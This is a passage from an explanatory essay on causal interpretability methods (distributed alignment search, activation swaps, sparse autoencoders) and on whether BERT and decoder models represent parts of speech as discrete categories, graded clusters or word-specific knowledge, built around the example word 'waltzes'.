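The network has in effect rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each internal number mixes them. If h₁ stored only the first input, copying it from a run in which both inputs are 1 would make the output "true", but the total rises only to −0.26. If we instead rotate the numbers back, swap the one that now stands for the first input and rotate forwards again, the total is 0.08 and the output is "true".

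Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The experimenter writes down an algorithm, and the computer adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until swaps in the network change its output as the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of separate subspaces (groups of directions), one for each variable in the algorithm and one for everything that doesn't affect behaviour.

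Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a BERT-base that judged pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The first sentence implies the second because every taxi is a car. A simple algorithm solves the task by checking whether one word implies the other and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not". These are the best matches at layer 9, with 256 directions for the largest swaps:

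| What the algorithm tracks | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Negation and the relation between the words | 1.00 |
| Only the relation between the words | 1.00 |
| Only the identity of the first sentence's word | 0.96 |
| Word identity, within the directions for the relation | 0.98 |

The last row shows that BERT stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them, despite the perfect scores. Geiger and colleagues could almost perfectly split the directions that seemed to represent the relation into directions for the individual words.

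Under the "waltzes" explanation, a search could find directions that behave like "noun" and "verb" but are made up of facts about "waltzes", "tangos" and other particular words. An experimenter would have to look for such facts inside the directions and test the directions on words not used in the search. Geiger and colleagues' scores are less informative about this because they measure accuracy on the same examples used to find the rotation.

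To use the method on CoLA, an experimenter would need an algorithm for a suitable class of sentences. It might reject sentences with two tensed verbs in one clause and no conjunction. The experimenter would search for a rotation using pairs of sentences with many different homographs, leaving out "waltzes", and then apply that same rotation to the "waltzes" sentence.

### Activations the model never produces

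All of these interventions can give later layers an activation unlike any they would normally receive. The label might change because those layers malfunction, rather than because the model has assigned the word a different part of speech. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines this problem.

The risk grows with the size of the shift. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which would move x in the invented example from −0.5 to 2.0 and raise the probability of "noun" to 0.98. If real nouns never had an x above 1, the result would be weak evidence of how the model normally processes nouns. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other values of α, so an abnormally large shift is less likely to explain their results. In the 2022 study, the probes with the most dropout became less helpful when the shifts continued longest, and the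 researchers suspected that the activations had moved too far from normal ones.

One remedy is to stop changing the activation as soon as it resembles an ordinary noun's, checking both the probes' predictions and its distance from real nouns' activations. Swapping in a whole activation from another sentence also helps, because the model has produced that activation before. Its context is still unfamiliar, though, because the other tokens' activations come from a different sentence. Swapping only part of an activation lacks this advantage, because the model may never have produced the resulting combination.

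The model's other judgements provide a further check. If shifting other nouns towards "noun" leaves correct labels unchanged, and shifting them towards "verb" causes rejections only where a verb would be wrong, then the intervention's effect is unlikely to come from a general malfunction. Harding also suggests measuring the effect at the next layer rather than at the final output, because side effects can build up in later layers. In an acceptability model, one could train a classifier on the first token's activation at each later layer to see where the judgement starts to change.

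### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues raised a different problem with interventions that swap only some directions. The swap can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, where a is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Later layers use only b, computing a score of 1.5b − 0.3, but b is always 0 in ordinary sentences, so the category has no influence on the model's judgements. Now suppose an experimenter swaps the average of a and b but keeps their difference. The average is 0.5 for nouns and −0.5 for verbs, so it seems a good place to look for the category.

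| Activation of "waltzes" | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Whole activation swapped for a noun's | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Only the average swapped | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

Swapping the average makes the model accept the sentence, but only by giving b a value it never normally has. Swapping the whole activation reveals the mistake, because the label doesn't change. An independent probe trained on a would also reveal it, because the probe would place the word halfway between noun and verb. A comparison with random shifts would not, because few of them would activate the pathway.

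Every experiment that shifts "waltzes" along a few directions should therefore also include a whole-activation swap. If the shift changes the label but the swap doesn't, the result is suspect. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the swap also brings in other properties of the source sentence, and one of these could cancel the effect of the category. Repeating the swap with several source sentences would make this less likely.

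### Alignments that fit too easily

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues raised another objection to distributed alignment search. A flexible enough map between a network and an algorithm can make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm.

The reason is much the same as for unlimited probes. If every sentence produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map could identify the sentence, compute the algorithm's steps itself and then return an activation that makes the network give the right output. The match would be perfect even if the network didn't compute those steps.

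Geiger and colleagues allow only rotations, which are far less flexible. They also tried their method on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed on small ones, but as they made the internal layer much larger than the 16-number input, they found more and more swaps that worked as the algorithm predicted. They take this as a check that the method cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The result also shows that a good score can come from the size of the search space, so anyone applying the method to BERT should run the same search on an untrained copy.

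Rival algorithms can also fit nearly as well as the intended one. In the BERT experiment above, an algorithm that tracks a single word's identity scored 0.96. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether interpretability methods can single out one explanation, classifies distributed alignment search as a method that starts with an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. The search therefore can't find an algorithm that nobody thought to try. For the "waltzes" sentence, the experimenter should at least compare an algorithm that counts verbs with one that stores which words usually follow "danced".

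This objection applies less to a shift based on part-of-speech probes. The probes are trained on annotators' tags, not on acceptability labels, so their training doesn't favour directions that change the judgement. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, selects directions that change the output in the desired way. A changed label on "waltzes" is therefore stronger evidence if the directions came from the probes, or if the search used only other words.

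## Is part of speech the right category to look for?

Probes that learn from a linguist's tags can only find directions that match those tags. Nobody gave BERT the tags during pretraining, so it may have learned groupings that match them only partly. For example, it might have one group for dance names and another for verbs of movement, but no group that covers all nouns or all verbs. In that case, saying that BERT took a noun for a verb would be approximate at best.

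Four recent studies are relevant to this question. One is on BERT, and the other three are on decoders, models that predict each word from the words before it.

### Groups in BERT that nobody defined in advance

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, looked for groups of words in BERT-base without choosing the categories first. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the pretrained model and kept the activations of about 210,000 word occurrences. They then clustered these occurrences, starting with each in its own group and repeatedly merging the two groups whose merger least increased the variation within groups, until 1,000 groups were left.

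Dalvi and colleagues compared the groups with existing tagsets only afterwards. They counted a match if at least 90% of a group's words had the same tag. In the last layer, 30% of the groups matched a fine part-of-speech tag, more than matched any other scheme they tried. With nine coarse tags, 50% matched.

Many groups were much narrower than a part of speech. BERT separated decimal numbers in percentages from those in sums of money, and one group contained only places in Germany. Three annotators inspected 279 groups from the last layer and found 243 of them meaningful. They described these groups with 174 different labels, 152 of which concerned meaning.

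The match with parts of speech could be partly accidental. A group of German place names would match the proper-noun tag even if BERT had grouped the words by meaning alone. The tags also came from a classifier built on BERT, so it might make some of the same errors as BERT.

However, the method was bound to split any large category. It produced 1,000 groups averaging about 210 occurrences each, so a general category of nouns could appear only in pieces. The annotators judged that 142 of 187 groups would still be meaningful if merged with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that there are broader categories than the ones the program found. Dalvi and colleagues also left out determiners, conjunctions and other function words, for which erasing part of speech hurt BERT's performance most. Their study therefore mainly covers nouns, verbs and adjectives, and it doesn't test whether BERT uses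 any of the groups.

### Part of speech in LLaMA's features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation of a model as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a very large learned set. Researchers call these directions features or latents, and hope that each one corresponds to a single recognisable property.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, asked whether any of these features correspond to parts of speech. They used Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, a decoder with 8 billion parameters, and an existing autoencoder with 131,072 features for its layer 30, near the output. Their text was an English corpus of about 252,000 words with the 17 Universal Dependencies tags. They proceeded in three steps:

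1. For each tag, train a linear classifier to separate words with that tag from all others, using the features as input. The training penalises the classifier for every feature it relies on.
2. Rank the features that count in favour of the tag, and take them from the top until at least one is active on 95% of the words with that tag.
3. Pool the selected features for all 17 tags, and train a new classifier to choose among the tags using only this pool.

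No part of speech was represented by a single feature. Nouns needed 34 features and verbs about 52, while coordinating conjunctions such as "and" needed only 4. There were 498 features in total, 12% of which served more than one part of speech. A classifier using only these features was 87% accurate. Accuracy fell to 69% when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of them with random features, and to 24% when they replaced all of them.

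The selected groups overlap a lot in use. Let M(c, c′) be the proportion of words of category c on which at least one feature from the group for c′ is active. The distinctiveness of a category is

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′)

where the sum runs over all 17 groups. If every group were equally active on every word, D would be 1/17, or 0.06. The average was 0.27. Nouns scored 0.34, which by this formula means that a noun activates an average of 2.8 groups, including its own. Verbs scored 0.30, or 3.1 groups. Some of the overlap comes from words like "drink", which can be either.

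The next table compares the features with other inputs to the classifier. Macro F1 penalizes both missed words and false matches for each tag and weights all 17 tags equally.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Features, layer 30, with one random tag per word | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Original activation, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Word vector, before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

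(The running text of the study gives 0.97 instead of 0.78 for the first macro F1, but the gap it reports between real and random tags fits the lower figure.)

The second row is the same kind of control task that other researchers have applied to probes. Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap that the identity of the word plays only a minor role. The last row counts against this, because a word vector has no information about the rest of the sentence but predicts the tags exactly as well as the features from layer 30 do. The gap could simply reflect each word's usual part of speech, as in other control tasks, and the study has no separate score for words like "waltzes" that can be nouns or verbs.

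An autoencoder with 131,072 features can split one broad property into many narrow ones, so the number of noun features does not show how LLaMA divides up its nouns. A linear classifier, which uses a single direction for each tag, gave better results on the original activations. LLaMA may therefore have a general noun direction even though the autoencoder splits it into 34 features. Bondielli and colleagues also caution that their results are not causal evidence.

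### How much of the difference between nouns and verbs is general?

If a model has a general category of verbs, then using "walk" as a verb instead of a noun should change its activation in much the same way as it does for "play". Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how far this holds. They took 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and averaged each word's activations separately for its two uses. They then split each average into four parts:

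M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the average over all words and uses, α(i) is common to both uses of word i, and β(c) is common to all the words when used in category c. The remainder, γ(i, c), is specific to word i in category c.

Suppose activations were single numbers, and "walk" averaged 4 as a noun and 2 as a verb, while "play" averaged 3 as a noun and −1 as a verb. The overall average is 2. "Walk" averages 1 above that and verbs average 1.5 below it, so we would expect "walk" as a verb to average 1.5. It actually averages 2, and the extra 0.5 is specific to "walk" as a verb.

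Houghton and colleagues applied this to six decoders, three from the Pythia family and three that learned from amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. To keep chance variation out of the results, they divided each word's occurrences into two halves and counted only what the halves agreed on. They also compared nouns used as subjects with the same nouns used as objects. The table shows each part's share of the differences between the averages, as a range over the six models:

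| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.657–0.846 | 0.828–0.904 |
| Category | 0.050–0.098 | 0.039–0.078 |
| Word in that category | 0.096–0.245 | 0.045–0.094 |

(The study prints the two ranges for "category" the other way round, but the shares for nouns and verbs then cannot add up to 1.)

The word itself accounts for most of the differences. In the model where it accounts for least, the share from noun-verb differences common to all the words must be 0.098, and the share from those that vary from word to word must be 0.245. So only 29% of what separates noun uses from verb uses in that model is common to all the words. The word-specific part was almost absent before the first layer and grew with depth, which means the models build it from context.

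A model's activations still show how a word is being used after the general difference between nouns and verbs is removed. Houghton and colleagues removed this difference from the activations of the largest model in each family, then trained probes to separate each word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probes were 90% accurate on one model and 94% on the other, against about 50% with shuffled labels.

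Given that result, the erasure experiments on BERT may underestimate how much the model depends on part of speech. Mean projection and LEACE equalise only the overall averages for nouns and verbs. If BERT resembles these decoders, "waltzes" as a noun would still differ from "waltzes" as a verb after erasure, and later layers could use the difference.

However, a word-specific difference may not be grammatical, because a word's noun and verb uses can also differ in meaning, and a probe could detect that instead. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no word-specific patterns. In 45% of the cases without such patterns, a network with a non-linear layer still developed a very small but measurable word-specific part. Some of what they found in the decoders may therefore be a side effect of how such networks compute.

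### One grammatical property in several pieces

None of these studies tests whether the narrower units affect what a model does, but Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) tested this for singular and plural in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter decoder, and on the word vectors of two larger decoders, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They took pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", copied the value of one feature from either phrase into the other, and measured across 367 verbs how far the model's preference moved between singular and plural.

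With sentences like "The man that the dog sees", eight features of Pythia's word vectors each moved the preference by at least 20% of the distance between singular and plural. The features differed in meaning, with one strongest on people and organisations ("women", "teachers", "companies"), another on objects ("balloons", "lamps") and a third on art, learning and religion ("poems", "saints"). So even grammatical number, which has only two values here, did not show up as a single feature.

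The eight features may not be separate. Lowering them one at a time in plural sentences moved the preference by 20% to 64%, and these effects add up to 360%. If each feature contributed its own share, the total should be near 100%. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some single features into several. The larger models had fewer such features for the same sentences, three in Gemma and two in Llama, and in each model one feature was clearly the strongest.

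Almost all the number features in the word vectors marked plurals, and just one, in Llama, marked singulars. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that these models treat a noun as singular unless something marks it as plural. A model might similarly treat a word as a verb unless something marks it as a noun. Its mistake about "waltzes" could then be a missing mark for "noun" rather than a false mark for "verb", and a correction would have to add something to the activation instead of replacing it.

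### From decoders to BERT

Only the study of latent groups examined an encoder, a pretrained BERT that had not been fine-tuned on acceptability. The study's main results come from the last layer, which is too late to affect an acceptability label, but the groups also matched parts of speech well in the middle layers.

Applying the decoder results to BERT requires more caution. A decoder processes "waltzes" without access to "across the room". An encoder can use those later words, so it may separate noun uses from verb uses more clearly. A decoder's upper layers also help predict the next word, so in LLaMA's layer 30, the features for one part of speech may be active on a word because that part of speech is likely to come next. BERT predicts the word in the same position, so it should have less overlap between features for the current word and features for the next one.

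The broad pattern probably carries over to BERT. BERT also starts with a fixed vector for each token and adds context layer by layer, so we would expect a large part that depends on the word and a smaller part that depends on its category. The exact shares and numbers of features will probably differ. If smaller models do split grammatical properties into more pieces, BERT-base may do so too, since it is much closer in size to Pythia-70M than to Llama.

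The probing of hidden words also points to a general part in BERT itself, because the model had no word to look up.

### Discrete categories

On the simplest view, BERT has one unit for nouns and another for verbs, and each word in a sentence activates one of them. Saying that BERT took the noun "waltzes" for a verb would then mean that the word activated the verb unit, and that later layers processed it as they process "eats" or "runs". This could fully explain an error. It would also connect the error to others, since any noun that activated the verb unit should cause similar errors.

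The activations in these studies don't divide cleanly by part of speech. The groups in BERT cut across the tags, LLaMA's noun and verb features overlap, and most of the difference between noun and verb uses in Houghton and colleagues' models is specific to the word. But even if the activations vary by degrees, BERT's later layers could still make an all-or-nothing decision, because they are non-linear and could treat every activation beyond some threshold as a verb. Only interventions on those layers could show whether they do.

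### Graded clusters

A second possibility is that nouns and verbs form loose clusters. Typical nouns have much in common, unusual ones have less, and some words fall between nouns and verbs. The linguist's tags would describe these clusters roughly, as names of colours describe regions of a continuous spectrum. This possibility fits the four studies best, because they found both a general difference between categories and much variation within them.

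*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion about language models in general. It argues that they reuse the same mechanisms across some grammatical tasks, but that these mechanisms are spread over many parts of the model and depend on word frequency. If that is also true of BERT, part-of-speech errors should be most common for rare words and for rare uses of common ones.

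On this view, saying that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb means that the word's activation was closer to those of typical verbs than to those of typical nouns, in the respects that affect later layers. This could still explain an error. To test this, the experimenter would measure how noun-like the activations for "tangos" and "letters" are in similar sentences that BERT accepts, move the activation for "waltzes" to the same level, and check whether the label changes.

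Deciding when the word's position counts as wrong is difficult. If BERT rejected the sentence because "waltzes" was slightly less noun-like than "tangos", though still among the nouns, then the word's position caused the error. But saying that BERT took the word for a verb would be an exaggeration.

### Knowledge of particular words

The third view is that BERT represents facts about particular words and constructions, but no general categories. The categories "noun" and "verb" would then be linguists' summaries of many such facts.

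The pure form of this view is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Houghton and colleagues found a general difference between nouns and verbs in all six decoders, and the hidden-word results suggest one in BERT. A mixed version is more plausible, in which models use both general categories and knowledge of particular words. They might rely on word-specific knowledge for an ambiguous word like "waltzes" even if general categories are enough for "letters".

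"BERT took a noun for a verb" would then mean that BERT processed "waltzes" in this sentence as it does in "she waltzes every Friday". This confusion could explain the error, because BERT might have accepted the sentence if it had processed the word as it does in "they danced waltzes". But the explanation would apply only to "waltzes". It would give us no reason to expect the same error with "tangos", and it wouldn't need the category "verb".

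An experiment could separate the three views by varying where the correction comes from. The experimenter would learn a direction from "verb" to "noun" using different sets of words, then shift the activation of "waltzes" by the same distance along each one. These are the effects on the acceptability score that each view predicts, assuming that the wrong category did cause the error:

| Words used to learn the direction | Discrete categories | Graded clusters | Particular words |
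|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words, such as "walk" and "play" | full | partial | none |
| Other dances, such as "tangos" and "polkas" | full | larger | little or none |
| "Waltzes" itself, in other sentences | full | full | full |

In the closest existing result, Ravfogel and colleagues' directions had a weaker effect on other types of relative clause, which fits the middle column. But relative clauses are not parts of speech, so the test on dance names might come out differently. If only the last row showed an effect, the researcher could still say that BERT confused two uses of "waltzes", but not that it has a category of verbs.
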